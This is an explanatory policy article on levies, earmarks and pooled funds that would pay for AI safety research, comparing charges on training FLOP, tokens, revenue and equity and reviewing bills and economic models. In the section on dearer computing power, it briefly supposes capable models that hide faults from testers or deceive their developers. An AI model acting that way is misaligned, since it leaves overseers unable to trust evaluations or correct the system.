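# Levies and earmarks to fund AI safety research from AI revenue and compute spending

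## What a safety research levy is and why it is proposed

A safety research levy is a compulsory charge on companies that develop or use artificial intelligence, which funds research to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. That research includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), evaluation (testing what a system can do and how it behaves) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside it). At the leading developers, safety research competes for chips and money with capability research, which aims to make systems more able and gets most of both. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate in *Racing to Safety* (2026) that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety.

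Governments could narrow that gap by subsidizing safety work, requiring developers to do it, or paying for it out of general taxation. A levy would raise the money from the AI industry. The idea has circulated since at least 2023, but most of the AI taxes that politicians and companies proposed in 2026 would fund other things, mainly support for displaced workers and payments to the public.

### Basic terms

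"Levy" is the broadest term and covers any compulsory charge, whether the law calls it a tax, a fee or an assessment. A tax in the strict sense, such as income tax, gives the payer nothing specific in return. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines taxes as "compulsory, unrequited payments" to government, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) starts from that definition. A fee pays for something the payer receives, such as a passport, or for the cost of supervising the payer's business.

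An assessment divides the cost of a public body among the firms it oversees or serves. For example, a New York State Senate budget bill authorizes the state's energy research authority to finance part of its research from an assessment on gas and electric companies. An earmark, also known as hypothecation, is a legal rule that reserves the revenue of a charge for a stated purpose. US fuel taxes, for example, go to the Highway Trust Fund, which pays for roads. A pooled fund collects money from several firms, and a separate body spends it. American telephone companies pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone service for low-income households.

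One charge can fit several of these categories. For example, a legislature could assess half a dozen AI developers, earmark the money for safety research and put it in a pooled fund in one section of a statute.

### Harms that developers do not pay for

An externality is a cost to outsiders that an activity's price does not reflect. Factory smoke is the textbook example. The British economist Arthur Pigou used it, among others, in 1920 when he argued that a tax could make the factory owner take the damage into account. Faivre and Cen apply the idea to catastrophic risks from AI, such as humans losing control of a system or someone using one to build a biological weapon. The developer keeps the profit from a more powerful model, while the risk falls on everyone, including people not yet born.

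A hypothetical example shows how this depresses spending on safety. Suppose a round of safety work costs a developer $10 million and would cut the expected harm from its next model by $100 million. If the developer would bear only $5 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it would lose $5 million by doing the work, so it skips the work even though society as a whole would gain a net $90 million.

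Competition makes this worse, because a rival that skips the work can release its model sooner. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which racing can have that effect. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) had earlier modeled racing developers that divide their computing power between safety and performance, and it raises a similar worry about developers that do not bear the full cost of a disaster. These theoretical results explain why a profit-seeking developer might underspend, but they do not show by how much real developers do.

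The $100 million is the weak point. A corrective tax should equal the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others, and Faivre and Cen concede that both the probability of a catastrophe and the expected harm are speculative. The harm also may not rise in proportion to the activity. A fuel tax works tolerably well as a price on pollution because a thousand motorists do roughly a thousand times the damage of one. But the first company to train a model at a new level of capability may add far more risk than the fifth company to match it. A flat charge per unit of computing power would then charge the leader too little and the followers too much. The externality argument therefore supports charging developers something, but it gives little help in setting the rate.

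The argument for taxing a harm also doesn't show how the revenue should be spent. A smoke tax makes a factory owner take the harm from the smoke into account even if the government spends all the money on schools. Spending the revenue on safety research therefore needs a separate justification.

### Findings that rivals use for free

That argument treats safety research as a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which is hard to keep from people who did not pay. A published method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users nearly fits this definition, because any developer can read the paper and apply the method.

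Suppose the method costs $10 million to find and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $20 million, so the research is worth doing, but no single developer will pay $10 million for a $4 million benefit. If each puts $2 million into a pooled fund, each ends up $2 million ahead. But a developer that stays out while the other four cover the cost ends up $4 million ahead, so each has a reason to stay out, and a voluntary fund may never fill. A compulsory levy solves this by requiring all five to contribute.

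Faivre and Cen make the same point about oversight, describing standards, incident reporting and evaluation tools as shared infrastructure that "no single company will fully fund on its own". In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to the international level, where countries as well as firms free-ride and no single legislature can tax them all.

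Levy money does the most good when it funds work that helps everyone and that no single company can profit from. The public-good argument for a levy applies only to findings that other developers can obtain, so a levy that paid for secret work would lose most of its justification. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), which proposes a subsidy rather than a levy, would give developers a 25 percent tax credit for security research only if they published the findings, with redactions where security required them. The argument is also weaker for work that improves a developer's own product. A company that sells a coding assistant, for example, already has good reason to stop it from deleting customers' files. Some safety research also advances capability, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, and a levy that funded such research could subsidize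 the capability work it was meant to offset.

A public good does not have to be funded by those who benefit from it; ordinary taxpayers, for example, fund a great deal of basic science. The case for charging AI developers in particular rests on both arguments: developers create the risk that makes the research necessary, and as a group they are the ones who will use its results.

### Correction, redistribution and oversight

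In a July 2026 paper, Faivre and Cen identify three purposes of AI taxation. A tax can correct behavior by putting a price on a harmful activity, so that firms do less of it, switch to something less harmful, or raise their prices and lose some demand. It can redistribute money from those who gain from AI to those it harms, such as residents near data centers whose electricity bills rise or artists whose work was used to train the models. Or it can fund oversight capacity, including the staff, audits, testing and enforcement that AI laws depend on but rarely fund. Little money is now available for oversight. Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that houses the government's AI testing center, at least $55 million for AI research in fiscal year 2026, with up to $10 million of it for the center.

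A safety research levy fits best under oversight capacity, but only loosely, since Faivre and Cen write about monitoring, auditing and "public research infrastructure" and do not name alignment research. They use the phrase "safety levy" for a charge, similar to a user fee, on the firms whose activities make oversight necessary. Their precedent is the fees on tobacco manufacturers that help pay for regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration.

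The goals of correcting behavior and funding oversight conflict, because a tax that reduces an activity also reduces its own revenue. For example, developers might buy 100 units of computing power a year with no tax, and ten fewer for every $1 million of tax per unit. At a tax of *t* million dollars per unit, they would buy 100 − 10*t* units, and the tax would raise *t* × (100 − 10*t*) million dollars a year.

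| Tax per unit | Units bought | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 90 | $90 million |
| $2 million | 80 | $160 million |
| $5 million | 50 | $250 million |
| $9 million | 10 | $90 million |
| $10 million | 0 | $0 |

Taxes of $1 million and $9 million raise the same amount, but the lower one barely reduces the activity, while the higher one eliminates nine-tenths of it. A regulator who wanted less computing power in use would choose the $9 million tax. That tax would give a research fund no more money than the $1 million tax, and one more increase would leave the fund with nothing.

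The two aims conflict only mildly at low rates. Doubling the tax from $1 million to $2 million raises $70 million more and reduces the activity by ten units, which serves both aims a little. Above $5 million, each increase reduces the fund's revenue. Less activity should reduce risk and therefore the need for research, but models already in use still need study, and a research program hires people for years at a time.

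Some proposals are meant to raise revenue and slow AI adoption, without giving either priority. In an op-ed in The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar argues for an AI tax to pay for jobs. He suggests adjusting the rate as needed, like the Universal Service Fund charge, which changes every quarter to bring in the required revenue. He also calls slower AI adoption "a feature as much as a bug". If adoption slowed so much that the tax base shrank, the rate would have to rise to bring in the same revenue.

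This suggests that a levy meant to pay for research should have a low rate and fall on something that payers will not readily cut back. Faivre and Cen give similar advice, based on theory. They say a corrective tax should apply as close as possible to the harmful activity, on a quantity the payer can still reduce, at a rate near the harm done. A tax that funds oversight can apply closer to profits or revenue, and its rate need only cover the cost of that oversight.

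### Which proposals would fund safety research

At least three proposals name safety research as a use of the money. Two were posted on an internet forum in 2023. One would have taxed the training of large models, using a formula that multiplied the amount of training data by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). At its example rate, a model of ChatGPT's size would owe $1 billion and a small skin cancer classifier 73 cents. It listed safety research as one possible use of the revenue, along with a universal basic income. The other would have taxed profits from AI to fund grants for nonprofit safety research. It estimated that about 400 people worked on AI safety in 2022 and that paying all of them would cost around $160 million a year, or 0.04 percent of US corporate tax revenue. Both taxes were meant mainly to slow AI development, and the more they slowed it, the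 less revenue they would raise.

The third is an opinion article, *The Case for Taxing AI* (O'Neil, 2025), written for Project Syndicate in November 2025 and reprinted by IPS Journal. O'Neil, a managing director at the Rockefeller Foundation, suggests an earmarked AI tax that might fund grid upgrades, education technology, worker training, open-source AI models, AI safety research and mental health protections. The article mentions safety research only in this list and gives no shares or amounts for any item.

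Other work allows for funding safety research without committing to it. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel pair a tax credit for safety research with a plan to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on "public safety initiatives", which may or may not include research. Faivre and Cen's oversight funding could also cover safety research. Gan reports that the economist Charles Jones, in a 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk, asks on the last page whether a tax on GPUs (the chips that train and run most AI models) should fund safety research.

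The better-known American plans do not include safety research, at least as press and academic accounts describe them. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden would spend some of the revenue from a new excise tax on displaced workers, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centers use and invest the proceeds in workers. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, in Faivre and Cen's summary, would support workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI’s Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on AI use to address the economic damage from automation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its own tax proposals in June 2026, which *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) describes as a way to cushion job losses. At the same time, the company announced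 $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill comes a little closer. It would take half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund, and the commission running the fund would include a member who covers AI safety, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). That member would help decide how to vote the public's shares. The fund's payouts would go to cash payments and services such as health care, education and housing.

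No law in force appears to reserve a charge on AI developers for safety research. The nearest enacted measure is New York's RAISE Act, which lets the state charge large frontier developers, but only to "defray the operating expenses" of administering the act, according to the bill text published by the New York State Senate. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act and California's similar law define a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and has annual revenue above $500 million. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total measures how much computing power went into training the model.

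### The decisions in order

The designer of a levy has to choose what to charge. A levy on computing power can be based on training, measured in FLOP, or on use, measured in tokens, the units of text or other data in which AI models take input, produce output and usually bill their customers. A levy can also be based on revenue, windfall profits or company shares. An assessment sets charges to cover the budget of a shared body. A government can also collect nothing and instead require each developer to devote a minimum fraction of its computing power to safety research, known as a safety compute share. A charge can be specific (a fixed sum per unit, such as per token) or ad valorem (a percentage of price or revenue), and the difference matters a good deal because AI prices fall so fast.

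The designer must next estimate how much the levy would raise, which depends on both the rate and how payers respond. The levy also needs a form that the courts will uphold and a legislature will pass. Diversion, the use of earmarked money for something other than its stated purpose, is then a risk, especially when the government is short of cash. Finally, the designer must decide who spends the money and on what. Developers and the researchers who apply for grants both know the research well and have a stake in where it leads. Either group could capture the fund, meaning that it comes to control the fund's decisions.

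## Charging for computing power, by training run or by use

A charge on the FLOP used in a training run applies only to the few companies that build the largest models, and only when they train one, while a charge on tokens applies to every company that sells AI services for as long as customers keep buying.

A training charge also falls mainly on capability research, while a token charge falls mainly on customers. Choosing between the two charges resembles a choice that Gan models, though without a levy. Gan's developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and must decide whether to take computing power for extra safety work from capability research or from customers. Taking it from capability research looks better when computing power has little effect on the pace of that research, because the developer then loses little time.

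### A charge on training runs

Proposals to charge by the FLOP are scarce. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on tokens, chips, cloud computing and data center electricity, but none on the FLOP of a training run. The closest is the 2023 forum proposal that multiplied a model's parameters by its training data. Engineers estimate training compute in much the same way, counting about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training data in a standard model. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

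At 10 cents per 10^18 FLOP, the charge on that model would be $12 million. If one chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour and rents for $2, the run would take about 83 million chip-hours and cost about $167 million, so the charge would add 7 percent to the cost. If a later chip did four times as much work for the same rent, the charge would add 29 percent without any change in the law.

A threshold would exempt small developers. The New York and California laws already set one at 10^26 FLOP, and Irwin and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, also used training compute as a proxy for risk. The legislature must then decide whether a model above the threshold owes the charge on all its FLOP or only on the excess. At 10 cents per 10^18 FLOP, the model in the example would owe $12 million under the first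 rule and $2 million under the second. The first rule raises more, but a developer that exceeds the threshold by a single FLOP owes $10 million, so some developers will stop just short of it.

Faivre and Cen call such thresholds brittle because firms restructure around them. A developer could train a model to just below the threshold, then train it further and call the result a new model. The law could prevent this by counting all the computing power used to train a model, including the earlier versions it builds on. But a small company that adapts someone else's large model would then be over the threshold from the start. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on any form of training would push such companies toward off-the-shelf models and away from useful adaptation. One solution is to apply the threshold to the total, charge each company only for the FLOP it adds, and exempt companies with low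 revenue.

Developers run many experiments before they settle on a design, and a charge on finished models alone would not cover the computing used in those experiments. A charge on all research computing would cover it, but would also tax safety experiments. The law could exempt safety experiments, but developers would then have a reason to label capability work as safety work.

A developer can calculate how many FLOP a training run took from the model's size and data, and the owner of the chips can calculate it from the hours they ran. Irwin and colleagues note that the large cloud companies already log how much computing power each customer uses and whether the customer is training a model or running one. A tax auditor could compare the developer's figure with the chip owner's. If the developer in the example reported 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but had rented 150 million chip-hours, it would have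 to explain the gap, which might have an innocent cause such as failed runs or idle chips.

When the developer rents its chips, one company can owe the charge and another can send it to the government. Faivre and Cen call the first the taxpayer and the second the remitter. A cloud provider could add the charge to the developer's bill and send the money to the government, as a shop does with sales tax. This is harder if the charge applies only above a threshold, because a developer could split its run evenly between two providers, and each would see only 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP and not know that the total had exceeded the threshold. The providers could collect from the first FLOP and let small developers claim refunds, but so few companies train above 10^26 FLOP that it would be simpler for providers to report usage and for the developer to file and pay.

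Some developers own their data centers, so a tax on purchases of cloud computing would miss their internal use. Faivre and Cen observe that such a tax would also encourage large firms to build their own data centers. The tax could be extended to internal use, but internal use has no sale price, so the tax would have to be a fixed sum per unit of computing. A charge per FLOP is a tax of this kind, and it treats rented and owned chips alike.

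Taxing electricity is cruder but requires no FLOP count. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. If a chip and its cooling drew 1 kilowatt, the charge would add 1 cent, or half a percent, to the $2 hourly rent. It would apply to both training and use, as well as to any email and video streaming in the same buildings. Salinas says the money could go to public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup and infrastructure, but does not list safety research.

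### A charge on tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax collected at the point of sale, as a percentage of what the provider bills. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a business that bought a chatbot to serve other businesses would owe nothing. Only AI companies above a revenue threshold would pay. The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens, calculate the tax and report it.

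Much of their paper concerns cheating. A developer has a reason to report fewer tokens to the tax authority than it bills to customers. Software can split the same text into tokens in several valid ways, and many models produce hidden reasoning tokens that an outsider cannot see. A developer could also quietly answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. Irwin and colleagues propose audits in three stages, each for use when the one before it fails:

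1. In a black-box audit, the cloud company checks the developer's token count from outside, using its own logs and whatever the model produces.
2. Under a norm-based tax, the authority gives up on the exact count and charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. The idea comes from countries such as Norway, which use standard values to stop companies from underreporting.
3. In a white-box audit, the developer shows outside auditors how the model generated its output. This stage comes last because it exposes trade secrets.

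Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so enforcement today would require the third. But a percentage tax on sales is easier to enforce than this suggests, because it depends on the amount billed, which an auditor can check from invoices and bank records, as with any sales tax. Token counts matter much more when the charge is a fixed sum per token, or when the developer gives tokens away or uses them itself.

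They also acknowledge that a FLOP tax might be easier to audit than their proposed token tax, and that laws already use FLOP thresholds. They still prefer tokens, partly because FLOP are a poor guide to the economic value of what a model does. Suppose a model needs a certain number of FLOP to write the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then halves that number. The website is worth as much as before, but the FLOP tax falls by half. They say the token tax would stay the same.

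That last step holds for a fixed charge per token but not necessarily for the percentage they propose. If competition forces the developer to pass its savings on, the price of 1,000 tokens falls and the tax falls with it. The example also matters less for a safety research levy, which does not need to track the value of the work that AI replaces. Irwin and colleagues would accept a hybrid of the two taxes. That would suit a research fund fairly well, because the token charge would bring in steady money and the training charge would reach the companies that build the most powerful models. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on tokens alone misses most of the development of those models.

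Companies buy a great deal of AI output for their own work, so a levy that exempted these purchases would have to charge consumers a higher rate to raise the same amount.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Representative Casar, who has argued for an AI tax, introduced a bill to create one with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs on August 6, 2026. The stated purpose of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) is to tax "artificial intelligence token usage" and establish a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The bill is before two House committees.

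*AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA, describes a tax under which a company would pay the larger of two amounts. The first is 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens it processes. The second is 3 percent of what it receives for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies. Both rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent and rise when it goes higher. Unemployment is measured by U-4, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. The tax would start one year after enactment, and the Treasury could suspend it in an extraordinary national emergency.

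In an interview that appears in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar said the two measures stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token" to lower their bills. But the token measure has a narrower role, because it raises a company's bill only when its tokens are worth more than one and a half times its revenue. If a company sells all its tokens at market price, their value equals its revenue, so 3 percent of revenue always exceeds 2 percent of token value. A company with $10 billion of AI revenue would owe $300 million under the revenue measure. If it also ran a large free service that brought the value of all its tokens to $20 billion, it would owe $400 million under the token measure. Whether free tokens count is unclear, because PRIA refers to tokens processed, while the sponsors describe the tokens that companies sell.

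The bill would tax companies that develop large foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on), sell access to them or modify them, and would exclude some research and nonprofit uses. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax because there may be no sale. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company using such a model would pay the tax if it did so to reduce workforce costs. Tax authorities would therefore have to determine why the company adopted the model.

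All the revenue would go into a trust fund for jobs. The new agency would make grants to states, cities, tribes, schools, unions and nonprofits to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, elder care, health, housing and infrastructure. Up to 20 percent of the fund could pay for job training each year. Safety research is not a named purpose, and no money is reserved for it. Leddy does include "scientific research" among the job programs the fund would support, so a university might conceivably win a grant to hire safety researchers.

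Some technology executives have said they would accept such a tax. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that Bill Gates has called for a tax on tokens and robots, and that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay 10 percent on its token use.

### A fixed sum or a percentage

The Casar bill uses percentages, whereas the investor Mark Cuban has proposed a charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens. Digital Today reports that the charge would apply to commercial providers but not to open-source models or models that run on personal devices. The revenue would help pay down the federal debt, according to Benzinga's *Mark Cuban Said He Was 'Crucified' For Backing Crypto Regulation*.

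A fixed charge per token and a percentage tax can raise the same amount at first but soon diverge as prices fall. Suppose customers buy 100 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million, for a total of $1 billion. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens and a 5 percent tax would each raise $50 million. If the price then falls to $1 per million and usage stays the same, the fixed charge still raises $50 million, while the tax raises $5 million.

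| | Price of $10 | Price of $1, same volume | Price of $1, ten times the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | 100 trillion | 100 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Sales before tax | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Fixed charge of 50 cents per million | $50 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| Fixed charge as a share of sales | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Tax of 5 percent | $50 million | $5 million | $50 million |

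The fixed charge now amounts to a 50 percent tax, without any vote to raise it, and after another tenfold fall in price it would amount to 500 percent. Customers would pay $1.50 per million tokens under the fixed charge and $1.05 under the percentage charge, so the fixed charge would probably keep sales below the volume in the last column. Revenue from the percentage charge follows total spending. When the price falls to a tenth, revenue holds steady if customers buy ten times as much and drops if they buy less than that.

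The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, estimates that token prices fell roughly 200-fold a year for two years running. At that pace, such a tenfold fall would take about five months. Even if prices fell only tenfold a year, a legislature would have to reset a fixed charge annually to keep it from becoming punitive. It could tie the charge to the average price, but that would in effect make it a percentage of the price.

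A fixed charge per token is also easier to avoid by redefining the token. A developer that packed twice as much text into each token and doubled the price per token would halve its bill under a fixed charge but owe the same under a percentage charge. The one real advantage of a fixed charge is that it works where there is no price, as with free services and a developer's own use. For a research fund, a percentage of sales is the better main charge, with a fixed charge only for tokens that nobody pays for.

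### When dearer computing power makes AI safer

A levy on computing power raises its price for safety work as well as for everything else. Jensen and colleagues modeled what follows. Each developer in their model buys computing power at the same price and splits it between performance, which raises its chance of winning a race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. The winner collects a prize unless a disaster happens, in which case every developer suffers a loss. If *P* is the computing power a developer spends on performance and *S* is what it spends on safety, then:

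performance = *B* × *P*^β

safety = *A* × *S*^α ÷ performance^θ

Here safety means the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance. *A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of work is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety, and if it is large, every gain in performance undoes much of the safety work.

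Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, more expensive computing power raises safety if and only if θ > α/β. Suppose a price rise makes every developer halve its spending on computing power for both safety and performance. Less safety work lowers the odds of a safe outcome, but weaker systems need less safety work. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that the odds are multiplied by (1/2)^(α − βθ), which is greater than 1 only when βθ is greater than α.

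With α and β both at 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. At θ = 2, halving computing power raises the odds of a safe outcome from 9 to about 12.7, which moves the probability from 90 to nearly 93 percent. At θ = 0.5, it lowers the odds from 9 to about 7.6, and the probability to 88 percent. In the second case, a levy on computing power does harm before anyone spends the revenue, because developers cut safety work and the slower progress in performance does not make up for it. These figures assume that developers keep the same split between safety and performance. Jensen and colleagues let developers change the split and found the same dividing line by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, which is strong evidence about the model but not a proof.

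Nobody knows the value of θ. It could be high if more capable systems are better at hiding their faults from testers. Jensen and colleagues suggest it could be low or even negative for products such as self-driving cars, which customers will not buy unless they are safe. They also cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow, which suggests that cheap computing power is good for safety. This evidence is weak, because findings about models that give rude or dangerous answers may not apply to models able to deceive their developers.

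A research levy would probably have only a small effect on safety, whether good or bad. If a 5 percent charge led developers to buy about 5 percent less computing power, the odds of a safe outcome would rise by about 2.5 percent at θ = 2 and fall by about 1 percent at θ = 0.5. The model also leaves out the research that the revenue would fund. Good research would raise *A*, the productivity of safety work, for every developer, and at θ = 0.5 a rise of little more than 1 percent would offset that fall. So at low rates, the quality of the research matters more than the levy's effect on the price of computing power.

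Exempting safety work from the levy would also help. In the equations, safety rises whenever θ is above zero if the levy reduces only the computing power used for performance. This supports charging large training runs rather than all computing power, but the argument depends on telling safety work from capability work, which is also a problem for safety compute shares.

Charging only the leading developers could reduce safety. Jensen and colleagues also studied subsidies that cut the price for one developer, and found that when θ is high, subsidizing the more productive developer is better than subsidizing its rival, because a developer with a comfortable lead can take more care. A levy that exempts everyone below a threshold does roughly the opposite, since it raises costs for the leaders and lets the followers catch up. The effect is slight at a rate of a few percent, but it would matter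 at rates high enough to slow the leaders down.

### The objection to taxing an input

Economists have a general objection to taxing computing power, however low the rate. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people finally consume rather than the goods businesses use to make other goods, so that businesses can produce as efficiently as possible. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, applies this to AI. Computing power goes into drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a tax on it raises the cost of all of them. Albrecht quotes the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who liken a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

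The Cato Institute (2026) argues that the tax can also build up each time a product is resold. Suppose a 3 percent charge applies whenever a company sells an AI service. A developer sells to a software company, which sells to a consultancy, which sells to a hospital. If each passes the charge on and adds nothing else, the hospital pays 9.3 percent more. A single company that did all three jobs would pass on only 3 percent. The charge therefore rewards companies for merging, whether or not that makes them more efficient.

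In *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), Korinek and Lockwood say a good tax on AI must distinguish final services from productive investment. Albrecht reads them as more sympathetic to a token tax that exempts sales between businesses than to a tax on chips and data centers, and Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that Lockwood is open to a token tax. Albrecht replies that a token tax with that exemption is just an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services.

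The strength of the objection depends on what the tax is for. Diamond and Mirrlees asked how to raise revenue without distorting production, and their result does not cover activities that harm outsiders. If training a powerful model puts the public at risk, one purpose of the tax is to make training more expensive. Albrecht accepts the principle of a corrective tax but doubts that it supports one here, because computing power may also benefit outsiders, for example through cheaper chips and inventions that build on AI. He would not base policy on claims of either harm or benefit. That is a fair criticism of a high corrective tax, because nobody has the estimate needed to set its rate.

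The economic objection to taxing compute has less force against a low charge that pays for research. Albrecht notes that the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate, so a 1 percent charge raises roughly a tenth as much as a 10 percent charge but does about a hundredth of the damage. He also quotes Korinek's view that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money", too little for large payments to the public. That may still be enough for a safety research fund, which needs far less than a universal basic income. Unlike most taxes on inputs, this one would also pay for something its payers can use.

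Casar answered the objection by telling the New York Times that corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI, while revenue from a tax on AI itself would grow as AI displaced workers. The equivalent argument for safety research is weaker, because the need for it depends on how capable the models are, and a company can train a dangerous model long before it sells many tokens from it.

### Moving computation abroad

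Training is easier to move than most industries, since a developer can send its data to chips in another country and bring back the finished model. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that a US compute tax would send investment abroad without slowing AI down. It names Brazil and Mexico as the newest hotspots for data centers and says the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a hub. Albrecht expects training runs to move to Canada or the Gulf states.

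Neither estimates how much computing would move abroad at a given rate, and the rate matters a great deal. The developer in the earlier example would save $12 million on a $167 million run by training abroad. That saving might decide which of two existing data centers it used but would hardly justify building a new one, whereas a 50 percent charge might.

A legislature can also charge developers for training regardless of where it takes place. If every developer that sold a model in the United States owed the charge on that model's training, a developer could not reduce what it owed by moving its chips abroad. It could escape the charge only by giving up American customers. But foreign cloud companies would hold the logs for training done abroad, so tax authorities would have to trust the developer's own figures or get help from other governments.

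Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens in the country of the user who is billed, so countries without AI developers could also collect revenue. Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already tax digital and cloud services this way, collecting the money through the seller. A tax only on American providers would encourage American businesses to buy from foreign providers, an objection that also appears in The AI Daily Brief.

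A token tax based on the customer's location still misses companies that download an open-weight model and run it on their own chips. They buy no tokens, so there is no sale to tax and no cloud company to report it. Irwin and colleagues consider this problem unsolved and suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and ways for chips to record their own use. A higher token tax would make self-hosting more attractive, which is another reason to keep the rate low.

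Smaller countries face a political obstacle as well. When European countries taxed the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American, the United States threatened retaliatory tariffs. Irwin and colleagues expect a similar reaction to token taxes and suggest that groups of countries adopt them together, since a large market is harder to punish than a single country.

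## Charging revenue, windfall profits or equity

A legislature can charge a developer on its revenue, profits or shares instead of on chips or tokens. These options differ mainly in when a research fund would receive money. A revenue charge raises money from the first sale, while a profits charge raises nothing as long as the developer is losing money. Under an equity charge, the developer pays in its own stock, so the fund immediately owns a claim on profits that investors expect years from now, but it may wait a long time for cash.

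### Large revenue and little profit

In October 2026 Ramzanali wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, were not profitable and so paid no federal corporate income tax. Anthropic's accounts, which it published before selling shares to the public in November, mostly support this. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts that profit at $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. In the next quarter revenue rose to $17 billion, but costs rose faster, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. Its operating loss for the first nine months of the year was about $1.3 billion. OpenAI was much further from profit in 2025, when it spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion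 (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026).

A 1 percent charge on Anthropic's revenue would have raised $333 million in those nine months, while a charge on its operating profit for the whole period would have raised nothing.

The result also depends on what the law counts as profit. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, sets out the company's figures for the first half of 2026, which offer at least five possible bases:

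| Base | Amount | Yield of a 1 percent charge |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $163 million |
| Cash from operations | $3.93 billion | $39 million |
| Operating profit before stock pay and non-cash donations | $1.62 billion | $16 million |
| Operating profit under standard accounting rules | −$693 million | $0 |
| Net profit | −$80.7 billion | $0 |

The net loss is so large mainly because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and their accounting value rose as investors valued the company more highly. A charge on net profit would therefore have exempted Anthropic because its value had risen. A single cost can also change the operating figure substantially. In the third quarter, a program that matches employees' donations added $2 billion in non-cash costs, without which the company would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

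A safety charge that used the income tax's definition of profit would allow the same deductions, including those for past losses. US law lets a company use past losses to offset up to 80 percent of a later year's taxable income. A developer that lost $20 billion and then earned $10 billion a year would pay tax on only $2 billion in each of its first two profitable years. Deductions also shrink the taxable profits of established companies. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 1.4 percent for Amazon, against a statutory rate of 21 percent.

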